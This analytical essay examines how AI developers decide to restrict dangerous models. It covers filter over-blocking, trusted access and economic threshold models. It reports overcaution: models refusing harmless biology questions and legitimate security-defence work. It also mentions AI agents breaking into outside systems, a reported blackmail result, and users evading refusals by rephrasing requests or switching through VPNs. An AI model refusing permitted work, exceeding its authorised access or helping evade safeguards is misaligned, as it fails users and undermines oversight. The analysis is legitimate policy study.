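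For a developer that has already built safeguards, the most valuable gain would be a law that requires its rivals to build them too. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage of taking more precautions, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to impose security requirements on developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a harsher version of this point in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that rules only companies with large legal teams can meet would let incumbents shut out newcomers.

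Le Pogam is right about the direction of the incentive, though rules limited to the most advanced developers would not affect most start-ups. They would burden a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic, by letting authorities block its releases and making it wait at least four times as long as it does now before using a much stronger model in its research. If Anthropic only wanted to burden others, it could have asked for the 14-day wait it already observes.

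### The charge that danger is marketing

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is often cited as a false alarm, and judging by the danger it posed, it probably was one. The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI was insincere, because the company had said it was being cautious under uncertainty, and within nine months it reversed its decision to withhold the model. But OpenAI was not selling a language model in 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue, and a company that didn't believe the warning could have done the same.

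*Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic, which was preparing to list on the stock market, may have been building excitement about a model, Mythos, that was not ready for release. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport writes that early independent tests implied that Mythos might be closer to a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. He quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to those of new iPhones, except that "the product is existential dread". Newport would almost entirely discount companies' claims until outsiders can verify them.

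Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* recounts that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was bending regulation to suit itself. He was milder about Mythos. Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing* reports that he complained that Anthropic had prompted a model more than 200 times to get an earlier, widely reported result about blackmail, but conceded that the hacking claims were "more on the legitimate side". The article also quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert, joking about Anthropic's "marketing schtick".

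Anthropic answers by pointing to the thousands of previously unknown flaws it says the model found across critical infrastructure. OpenAI made a similar case for Astra, which found and used two unknown flaws during one evaluation. Such flaws are better evidence than a benchmark score because the software's maintainers can check whether they exist. After OpenAI reported the Brotli flaw, the tool's maintainers published a record of it. A real flaw meets part of Newport's demand for verification, though it doesn't prove that the model meets a written threshold or that an older model would have missed the flaw. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July also made it much harder to argue that leading models' hacking ability was invented.

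The developers cite what they have given up as evidence of their motives. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Economists treat a sacrifice as a credible signal only if someone insincere would be unwilling to make it. Withholding a model therefore doesn't support the developers' case if it was profitable, but sceptics can't easily call it a profitable stunt if it cost billions in sales. Neither side has the sales figures that would settle this.

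Two of this year's decisions suggest that developers see caution as bad for business. In February, as Axios noted, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them. It would have had no reason to do that if it expected to profit from pauses. The public learned from a newspaper report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, with no launch like the one for Mythos. It is hard to see much marketing value in quietly withholding a model because it misbehaved.

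The hacking claims about Mythos were probably true in substance, and they were also good publicity. A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still consider its investors when deciding when to announce it, how to word it and whom to invite. Anthropic's announcement before its listing fits that description, but this is weak evidence, because almost anything a company does in the year it goes public would fit too.

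### When the net cost is large, small or negative

The cost of a designation to the developer depends heavily on whether the dangerous ability is also what customers pay for. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is good at hacking because it is good at understanding and changing complex software, and programmers buy it for the same skill. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. If a filter can't separate attackers from ordinary programmers, the developer loses part of its main business. Few biology filters would have that effect on a company whose customers mostly write code.

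Judging by Anthropic's later models, the separation can work fairly well outside the restricted fields. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But for cybersecurity, where the gap would presumably be largest, the company published only Mythos's scores. A second designation should cost the developer less than the first, because it can reuse its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, built Astra's safeguards on those it had developed for GPT-5.6.

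The cost rises steeply if the developer has no safe version to sell, because it loses the revenue from the model. It also rises steeply if the restriction applies to the developer's own researchers, because this delays every later model that the restricted one would have helped to build. A company growing as fast as OpenAI can tolerate a two-week pause, but it might lose its lead in a six-month one, especially if its rivals kept working.

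A developer can benefit from a designation when it would lose little by delaying a wide release. The model may be unfinished, or the company may lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants it. A restricted release then loses few sales, and the developer still gets the publicity, the high prices and perhaps a rule that binds its competitors. This gives it a reason to designate even a harmless model, and outsiders who can't test the model have no good way to object.

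## What over-designation costs users, researchers and defenders

Designating a model can affect even its harmless uses. When a doctor asks a designated model about a patient's blood test, a filter can send her question to a weaker model. She had no part in the designation and can't tell whether it was correct. She gets a worse answer whether or not the designated model is dangerous, but the filter hinders some attackers only if it is.

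False positives are hard to prove, so the best evidence of what they cost users comes from models that may well deserve their designation.

### From a designation to a blocked request

Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It wrote rules about which biology topics the model may handle, used them to produce training examples, and trained a request classifier on those examples. When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable fallback model.

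The designation concerns weapons, but the rules also cover dual-use work, meaning research that could help either a drug company or a weapons programme. The classifier widens the restriction further by blocking some questions that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. People who want to misuse a model can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a filter that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would miss them.

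A model may also refuse a request when no filter is in place, because developers train models to turn down requests that look harmful. Undesignated models do this too, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a designation caused it.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

In an invented example, people send a model 10 million biology requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

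| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 90 | about 100,000 |
| **Answered** | 10 | about 9,900,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 blocked requests is malicious, even though the filter correctly allows 99% of harmless requests. This is a base-rate effect. When nearly all requests are harmless, wrongly blocking a small share of them produces far more blocks than catching most of the malicious ones.

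The filter may still be worth having. If each wrong block costs a user $5 worth of time, the total is about $500,000. The filter's benefits exceed that cost if each malicious request it stops would have caused more than about $5,600 of harm on average. The average could easily be higher than that if even one of the 90 could have contributed to a pandemic. But most malicious requests would never lead to an attack, and someone whose request fails can rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried seven times would have a better than even chance of succeeding. Developers can make repeated attempts harder by closing accounts that trigger many flags.

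The example also assumes that somebody knows which requests are malicious. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases of worrying research that Anthropic found. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for a project to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

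Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that such research can have legitimate purposes and that Anthropic could not determine what the researchers intended. Anthropic closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide it. That was a reasonable decision, but nobody can say with confidence whether those users were malicious. If they weren't, losing an account hurt them much more than a single blocked question would have.

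### Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology questions deliberately blocked. Fable also wouldn't discuss security, chemistry or distillation (training another model on a model's answers), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic warned that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello'*. That average includes programmers who never mention biology, so a biologist could expect to trigger the safeguards almost every day.

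Complaints began within a day or so. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable passed "What are mitochondria" to the weaker Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported being blocked at the start of new sessions in Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was "Hello". The classifier may have reacted to the background material that such tools send along with the user's words. Osmani listed a variable named DNA and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish among the triggers.

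Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking so much. The first was that good biology is hard to tell from bad. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The second was that building a more precise filter before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

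The argument about time is a good one for programmers, who got Fable sooner. Biologists were little worse off than if the launch had been delayed, because they would have been using an Opus model either way. If Fable had launched with a finished filter, they would have had two more months of its help with everyday questions. Anthropic does not say whether it could have started on that filter earlier. A US order also forced it to take Fable offline for part of June, so the filter was not responsible for all the access users lost.

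In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June guest post, an anonymous biologist complained that Anthropic's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist said that the company had offered no well-founded empirical case that current models enable mass murder more than other technologies do, and that whoever claims a special danger should have to prove it. That burden of proof is the reverse of the "cannot rule out" standard. Under either rule, deciding how much evidence is enough requires some estimate of the harm each kind of error causes.

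The biologist also argued that even unlimited machine intelligence would not speed up biology very much, because researchers have to wait for slow experiments. If that is right, a weapons maker has to wait too, which is a reason to doubt the danger. But blocking the model would also delay new medicines less than the writer fears. Both harms would therefore be smaller, and the argument doesn't establish which would shrink more.

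### The August update and what stayed blocked

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable would now usually help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and would give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, wrote that the over-blocking had become a running joke by then, and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

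If nearly all the earlier fallbacks were on harmless requests, Anthropic removed about 85% of the wrong ones. The same cut in the invented example would reduce wrong blocks from 100,000 to 15,000. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no catch rate. If the catch rate in the example had fallen from 90% to 85%, the developer would have let through five more malicious requests and 85,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends almost entirely on how much harm those five requests could do.

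Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested the next version, Fable 5.1, on the day it was released in September. In 10,552 test runs, the model refused every long task and nearly all the tasks about biosecurity and therapeutics. On one drug-research benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

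LatchBio's results are compatible with the 85% figure because its benchmarks are largely professional work, some of which Anthropic blocks on purpose, while the August update mostly helped people with everyday questions. But LatchBio also found refusals where the danger was less clear, such as working out how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. The refusal rate also varied with the software LatchBio used to run the model. On one benchmark, it was 49.3% with one program and 16.8% with another, a difference that is hard to explain by the danger of the questions.

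Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started working, typically after four commands. A filter that keeps checking a long task has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly stopped 1% of harmless steps, and each step were independent, it would interrupt 63% of harmless 100-step tasks. The user then loses the work done so far as well as the answer, so LatchBio advises users to set up a fallback model.

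### What the fallback saves

When a request falls back from Fable to Opus, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference is close to zero for a question about mitochondria, which Opus can explain well, but it is larger for difficult analysis. LatchBio gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 a task in which several programs had counted the missing stretches in a genome and disagreed. Fable counted only the stretches that at least two programs had found, while Opus added all the counts together and greatly overcounted. A researcher whose request fell back to Opus would have received a wrong answer.

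The public complaints therefore give a distorted picture of the harm, because the blocked greeting and the fish are funny and easy to share but did almost no damage. The larger losses probably fell on professionals. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had a big lead over other platforms as a drug discovery tool. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reported the company's claim that the model could speed up some aspects of drug design tenfold. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, and faster design doesn't mean equally faster medicines. But if the claims are even partly true, Anthropic was withholding something valuable from the people best able to use it.

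This evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic over-designated Fable 5. The company maintains that its assessments show significant uplift, and in August it changed the filter but kept the designation. The 85% cut shows how coarse the first filter was. If Anthropic is right about the model, its avoidable error was blocking questions about lab results, and the blocks on virology may be justified. If it is wrong, all the blocks resulted from over-designation, though users would have had the same experience in either case.

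### The restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction that Anthropic had described only in its system card, a long technical document that accompanies a release. If the system classified a request as seeking help to develop a leading AI model, it would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic at first defended this, telling Fortune (2026) that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break its terms.

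After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation for hiding it. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

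Anthropic warned Fortune that making the restriction visible might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers. But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A researcher who sees a fallback can rephrase the question or use another company's model, while one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Hidden restrictions also harm researchers the system never flagged, because they can no longer tell whether a poor answer is an ordinary error. And because users can't report blocks they don't know about, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that false positives would be rare.

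Unlike the biology filter, this restriction on help with AI development also protects Anthropic's business. It may slow down reckless developers, but it hampers Anthropic's competitors too, so the company had a commercial reason to draw the boundary widely.

### What defenders lose

Filters are a particular problem for security teams because they study the same software flaws and malicious programs that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused to help defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Because all the requests were legitimate, any refusal was a mistake.

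The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate varied widely by task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. They also refused requests more often when the user said the work was authorised, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who pretend to be security researchers. That suspicion would be reasonable, since anyone can claim to be a defender.

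Banning fewer words would probably not stop models from refusing legitimate defensive requests. Researchers trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse. A program that used numerical representations of each request's meaning rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 83% of the time. A program that used only attack-like words and claims of authorisation did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to refuse requests that are similar in meaning to harmful ones, as many defensive requests are.

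Several features of the study limit what it can show about today's models. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, which refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of requests respectively. The researchers used software to detect typical refusal phrases, and also counted vague or generic advice as refusal. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a plainer account of the work, calls the 12.2% "outright refusal", which overstates it. Each conversation had only one turn, so the figures don't account for users who rephrase a question and then get help.

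Some of the comparisons also rely on few requests. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack-like words, and that about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, the group with the study's highest refusal rate, 50%. Users who wrote attack-like words may also have asked for riskier things, in which case the words would explain only part of the difference. More importantly, Campbell and colleagues studied refusals that they attribute to general safety training. Their results show that developers find it hard to separate defenders from attackers, but not how many extra refusals a designation causes.

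Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes a refusal during a real emergency in July. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its main cloud model refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco, who writes for the security firm Cisco Talos, notes that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business. A hospital in the same position would probably have had to do the work by hand.

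Bianco and Campbell both argue that refusals favour attackers, who can choose tools that don't refuse. This is true when those tools are good enough, but less so when the restricted model is much better at hacking than anything freely available, because attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. Restricting such a model also withholds the most from defenders, which is why developers have tried to give the two groups different access.

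### Who gets trusted access

Under trusted access, developers check who users are instead of relying on what they claim in a prompt. Anthropic runs one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, whose safeguards permit more of their work than Fable's do. Anthropic has also extended Project Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

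Vetting users can reduce wrong blocks with little loss of safety. Suppose vetted users in the invented example send 40% of the harmless requests and two of the 100 malicious ones, perhaps through a stolen account. Exempting them from the filter would prevent about 40,000 wrong blocks and let through about two more malicious requests. This depends on how well the developer vets people. The chikungunya researcher had an institutional affiliation, so a developer that trusted anyone with one might have exempted the kind of user it most wanted to examine.

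The programmes also arrived late for biologists. In August, two months after Fable's launch, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. It had enrolled only the first participants in a life sciences programme it was setting up with the US government. It was also offering free or discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but a biologist with one still couldn't use Fable for professional research. By September, vetted life scientists could use Mythos 5.1. Researchers can apply through Anthropic's current product page, but it lists no date for a decision, so a laboratory can't plan a project around access.

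Applicants give up some privacy too. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A drug company may not want details of its unpublished compounds on someone else's servers for a month, and a security team may have promised its clients not to share their data. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, eligible security customers that already have an agreement that Anthropic won't store their data can keep that agreement, but the company mentions no such exception for life scientists.

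Approved users can still be refused. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block work such as ransomware development for everyone. Approved users who believe the filter has wrongly blocked them can submit a form describing the block, an option ordinary users don't have. The form is little help to someone responding to an attack in progress.

The people and organizations most likely to miss out on access are those that can't easily prove who they are or what they do, such as independent researchers, students without a sponsoring laboratory, and small hospitals with no security team to apply for them. Some of them need the help most because, unlike a large bank, they can't afford to hire experts instead.

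Those left out can turn to an open-weight model, which has no waiting list and lets them keep their data to themselves. But they need suitable computers and the skill to run it, and may get a weaker model. Bianco recommends that security teams keep an open-weight model ready or avoid models that refuse. This is sensible advice for an individual team, but if many teams follow it, developers lose some of their ability to detect misuse, because they receive no records from models run on private computers.

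### How much of the loss reaches the developer

Customers who can't get what they need can complain or leave, which gives the developer some reason to avoid blocking them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented that release as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) likewise described a release designed to address customers' concerns. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, so it might have reduced them anyway, but the complaints probably made the work more urgent.

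The fallback weakens this pressure. A subscriber whose biology question goes to Opus has usually paid for the month already, and she may keep her subscription because Fable is still good at everything else. Anthropic then loses nothing, even though she got a worse answer.

Even when a customer leaves, the developer loses less than the customer does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory pays $200 a month for a model that saves it $5,000 worth of work. If a designation makes the model useless to the laboratory and it has no substitute, the laboratory is $4,800 a month worse off after saving the subscription fee. The developer loses at most $200 in revenue, or 4% of the total loss.

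A developer's lost sales can also overstate the harm to society. If the laboratory switches to an equally good rival, the developer still loses $200, but the rival gains it and the laboratory is barely affected. A developer worried about competitors may therefore care more about a false positive that does little damage than about one that leaves users with no alternative.

Other losses fall on people who were never customers. A patient may wait longer for a drug because its designers had to use a weaker model. A hospital may postpone operations because its security team worked more slowly during an attack. These patients have no subscription to cancel and are unlikely to learn that a filter was involved. When the designation is mistaken, their losses and the uncompensated losses of users are the externality of over-designation.

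## The developer's threshold and the socially best threshold

Testing usually gives a developer a probability that its model has a dangerous capability. Whether that probability is high enough to justify a designation depends on the losses each outcome would cause and whose losses the decision-maker counts.

### Deriving the two thresholds

An impartial decider counts everyone's losses equally, whether they fall on shareholders, users or strangers. She thinks the model has the capability with probability p. If she designates the model, society loses D, the designation cost, which includes the developer's losses and the help users go without. If the model has the capability, the designation also prevents harm worth H, the averted harm.

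Society pays D whether or not the capability is present, but it avoids H only if the capability is there. On average, a designation therefore prevents harm worth p × H. Designating is worth the cost when

p × H > D, or equivalently p > D/H.

The socially best threshold is D/H. It falls when designation imposes a smaller burden, for example because a filter blocks fewer harmless requests, or when the possible harm is worse.

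Statistics textbooks usually state the rule in terms of the two errors. If a false positive costs F and a false negative costs N, the decider should act when p exceeds F/(F + N). The two versions agree, as society's losses in the four possible outcomes show:

| | The capability is present | The capability is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Designate** | D | D |
| **Do not designate** | H | 0 |

F and N measure how much worse each error is than the correct decision. A false positive causes a loss of D, while a correct clearance causes none, so F = D. A missed capability causes a loss of H, but catching it would have caused a loss of D, so N = H − D. The textbook threshold, F/(F + N), is then D/(D + H − D), which simplifies to D/H.

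A common mistake is to set N equal to H, which gives a threshold of D/(D + H). This is too low because it leaves out the cost of catching the capability. The error hardly matters when H is a hundred times D, but it can matter a good deal for a developer whose own two costs are closer together.

A developer that looks only at its own finances compares smaller amounts. It pays a share a of the designation cost, or aD, and would lose a share b of the averted harm, or bH. It designates when p × bH exceeds aD, so its threshold is

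(a/b) × (D/H).

Whether this threshold differs from society's depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A company that bore 1% of each cost would make the right decision, because the ratio of 1% of H to 1% of D is the same as the ratio of H to D. If a is larger than b, the company's threshold is too high and it clears models that it should designate. If a is smaller than b, it designates models that it should clear. Competition can push a above 1, because sales that a developer loses to a rival are not lost to society. Legal liability can raise b.

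### An invented example

Suppose that designating a model would cost society $200 million and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the capability is present. Society's threshold is then 1%. The developer would bear $100 million of the designation cost, so a is 0.5. It would lose $400 million if it missed the capability, which is 2% of the harm, so b is 0.02. The ratio a/b is 25, and the developer's threshold is 25%. Dividing $100 million by $400 million gives the same answer directly. (The slip described above would have given 20%.)

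These numbers are all invented. They produce the following decisions:

| Probability of the capability | Expected harm to society | Best for society | Developer's expected loss | Best for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 million | Clear | $2 million | Clear |
| 5% | $1 billion | Designate | $20 million | Clear |
| 24% | $4.8 billion | Designate | $96 million | Clear |
| 30% | $6 billion | Designate | $120 million | Designate |

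Between 1% and 25%, the developer clears models that society would want it to designate. At 24%, clearing the model saves the developer an expected $4 million but costs society an expected $4.6 billion more than designating it would. An extra incentive of just over $4 million would lead the developer to designate the model at 24%, but at 5% the incentive would have to be about $80 million.

The developer's threshold can also exceed 100%. If a missed capability would cost the company less than $100 million, the company is financially better off not designating the model, even when it is certain that the capability is present. But publicity and high prices might reduce the developer's net cost of designation to under $4 million. Its threshold would then fall below 1%, and it would designate models that would be better for society on ordinary terms.

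Developers have not published the figures needed to calculate the real value of a. The real value of b varies greatly depending on whether anyone traces the harm to the model, so a single value such as 2% is an average.

### The same test result, two honest decisions

Suppose that 5% of models like this one have the capability. The developer runs a test that catches 80% of capable models and correctly clears 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

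| Test result | Models with the capability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |
| **Negative** | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

A positive result raises the probability above both thresholds, so either decision-maker would designate the model. A negative result leaves the probability at 1.2%, which is below the developer's threshold but just above society's, so the developer clears the model even though a decision-maker acting for society would designate it.

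Neither has misread the evidence, but in public their disagreement would probably sound like an argument about it. The company would point out that its test found nothing, and its critics would reply that the test can't rule the capability out. Both statements are true. If scientists reported a probability and left the decision to others, as Richard Jeffrey proposed, it would at least be clear that the two sides disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and for whom.

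The developer's policy of designating only models that test positive is still far better for society than designating none, which would cost $1 billion per model on average. Under the developer's policy, society loses $227 million per model, $27 million in designation costs and $200 million in harm from missed capabilities. Designating every model would cost slightly less than the developer's policy, at $200 million. Most of the benefit comes from designating models that test positive, which the developer does willingly.

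Better evidence can end the disagreement without changing either threshold. If the test caught 90% of capable models, the probability that the model is capable would be about 0.6% after a negative result and 32% after a positive one. Both deciders would then clear the model in the first case and designate it in the second.

A milder response can also help, because each safeguard has its own costs and benefits. Suppose a narrow filter would cost society $20 million and prevent half of the harm, or $10 billion. The filter is worth using at probabilities above 0.2%. Moving from the filter to a full designation costs another $180 million and prevents another $10 billion of harm, so it is worth doing only above 1.8%. At 1.2%, the best choice for society is the filter alone. Many arguments over whether to designate a model might be easier to settle if they were about how much to restrict it.

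### How hard the developer looks

So far we have assumed that the test is free and its quality is fixed. In practice the developer decides how much to spend on testing, and that decision also depends on how much of the cost of false negatives and false positives the developer bears.

If the developer in the example ran no test, it would have only the initial 5% probability to go on, so it would clear the model and expect to lose $20 million. The original test reduces its expected loss to $17.5 million, so the test is worth $2.5 million to the company. The same test is worth $773 million to society, because it reduces expected losses from $1 billion to $227 million. If the test cost $10 million to run, a developer that cared only about its own finances would skip it.

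Improving the catch rate from 80% to 90% would be worth another $1.5 million to the developer and $99 million to society. The developer therefore has little reason to buy the better evidence that would end the disagreement. Equal cost shares would not solve this problem, because a company that bore 1% of both costs would have the right threshold but would value a better test at only 1% of its value to society.

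Weak testing also distorts the probability that everyone else relies on. Suppose the developer's elicitation was half-hearted and the test really caught only 40% of capable models. After a negative result, there would still be a 3.4% chance that the model had the capability. An outsider who believed the test caught 80% would put that chance at 1.2%. Having testers report a probability and officials choose the threshold does not remove the developer's influence if the developer controls how hard the testers try.

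Economists have studied a similar problem in accident law, where a company may not know whether its product is dangerous. The classic analysis is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that a company has the socially best incentive to find out about the danger if it must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. If it pays only when it was careless, the result depends on the details of the legal rule. An AI developer that expects to pay for 2% of the harm bears far less than the full liability behind Shavell's favourable result.

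A company can be better off not knowing whether its product is dangerous, even if finding out is free. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied companies that dislike risk and can buy insurance. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can insure at a price based on the average danger. Once it finds out, it pays the price for whichever kind of product it has, so finding out exposes it to the risk of a higher price. Knowing also helps it take the right precautions, but that benefit may be too small to make up for the risk.

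Duties to act on bad news can have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared companies that must disclose what they learn about their products with companies that may stay silent. Companies that may stay silent investigate more, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent company, since it may not have investigated. Either system can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra investigation outweighs the harm from withholding bad results.

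Polinsky and Shavell's model concerns harm to customers, who buy less of a product they suspect is harmful. Strangers at risk from an AI model can't do that, so an AI developer should lose less money by staying silent. But the effect on investigation still applies. Suppose a safety framework required the developer in the example to designate any tested model with more than a 1% chance of the capability, and set no rule for untested models. Either test result would force a designation, which would cost the company $100 million. Leaving the model untested would cost it $20 million on average. The company would therefore save an average of $80 million by not testing, even though the rule was meant to make it careful.

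Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when investment in testing dries up. They place models on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The chance that every test misses a dangerous model falls exponentially with the sum of the sensitivities between the threshold and the model's true level. In one illustration, with the threshold at 5 and models rising to 10, a weak but consistent set of tests misses the crossing slightly less than 10% of the time. If its sensitivity collapses above level 6, the failure rate rises to about 40%.

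Bova and colleagues argue that competition could cause such a collapse. Developers pay for tests early on, then spend less on new ones as the rewards for a quick release grow, and their models eventually outgrow the old tests. The estimates stay accurate for a while before they become badly wrong, so early success could give false reassurance. The simulation's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues assume the fall in spending. They also leave out false positives, which omits one downside of testing more.

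A developer facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put its effort into tests that justify the dismissal. In the example, 95 of the 135 positive results are false, so a manager who dismissed a positive result as a mistake would be right about 70% of the time. But the 30% chance that the result is correct is above even the developer's own threshold, so the result still justifies a designation.

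### A related model of firms that use AI

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, finds a similar gap between private and social choices among firms that use AI in their own operations. In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI makes the firm more productive, but Choi assumes that the firm also gives more capable systems wider access to its data and more authority to act, because its internal controls have not kept up. A break-in therefore does more damage when the AI is better. Choi limits the model to firms that fit this assumption about access and authority, and does not claim that it holds for all AI systems.

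When losses from a break-in are high enough, a firm in this position responds to better AI by deploying less of it. Choi then adds harm to outsiders, such as customers and business partners, who lose e dollars for each dollar the firm loses. The firm ignores their losses and always deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society.

Choi's firm bears the whole cost of holding AI back, so a is 1, and it bears 1/(1 + e) of the harm. Choi sets e at 1 in an illustration for financial services, so b is one half. The firm's deployment index is 1.84. The social best is 0.26 if a regulator can limit deployment but has to leave security spending to the firm, and about 0.53, by Choi's formula, if the regulator can choose security spending too. A regulator that can't make the firm protect its systems adequately has to restrict deployment more. Similarly, someone who can't check how hard a developer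 tested its model should put less trust in a clean result.

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real firms. Choi scaled the firm's losses using industry data on the cost of data breaches, but chose the values of e for illustration and left out competition. The modeled firm's own systems get hacked, so it has a fairly strong reason to be cautious. A developer whose model helps someone attack an unrelated hospital has less at stake. To match the 2% share in the running example, e would have to be 49.

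In Choi's model, a firm can deploy much less AI than it would if there were no risk and still deploy more than is best for society. Likewise, a developer may restrict some of its models, at real expense, and still have a threshold that is too high.

### When nobody knows the size of the harm

Nobody can calculate H with much confidence for an attack that has never happened, so D divided by H is less precise than it looks. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They also warn that a numerical risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

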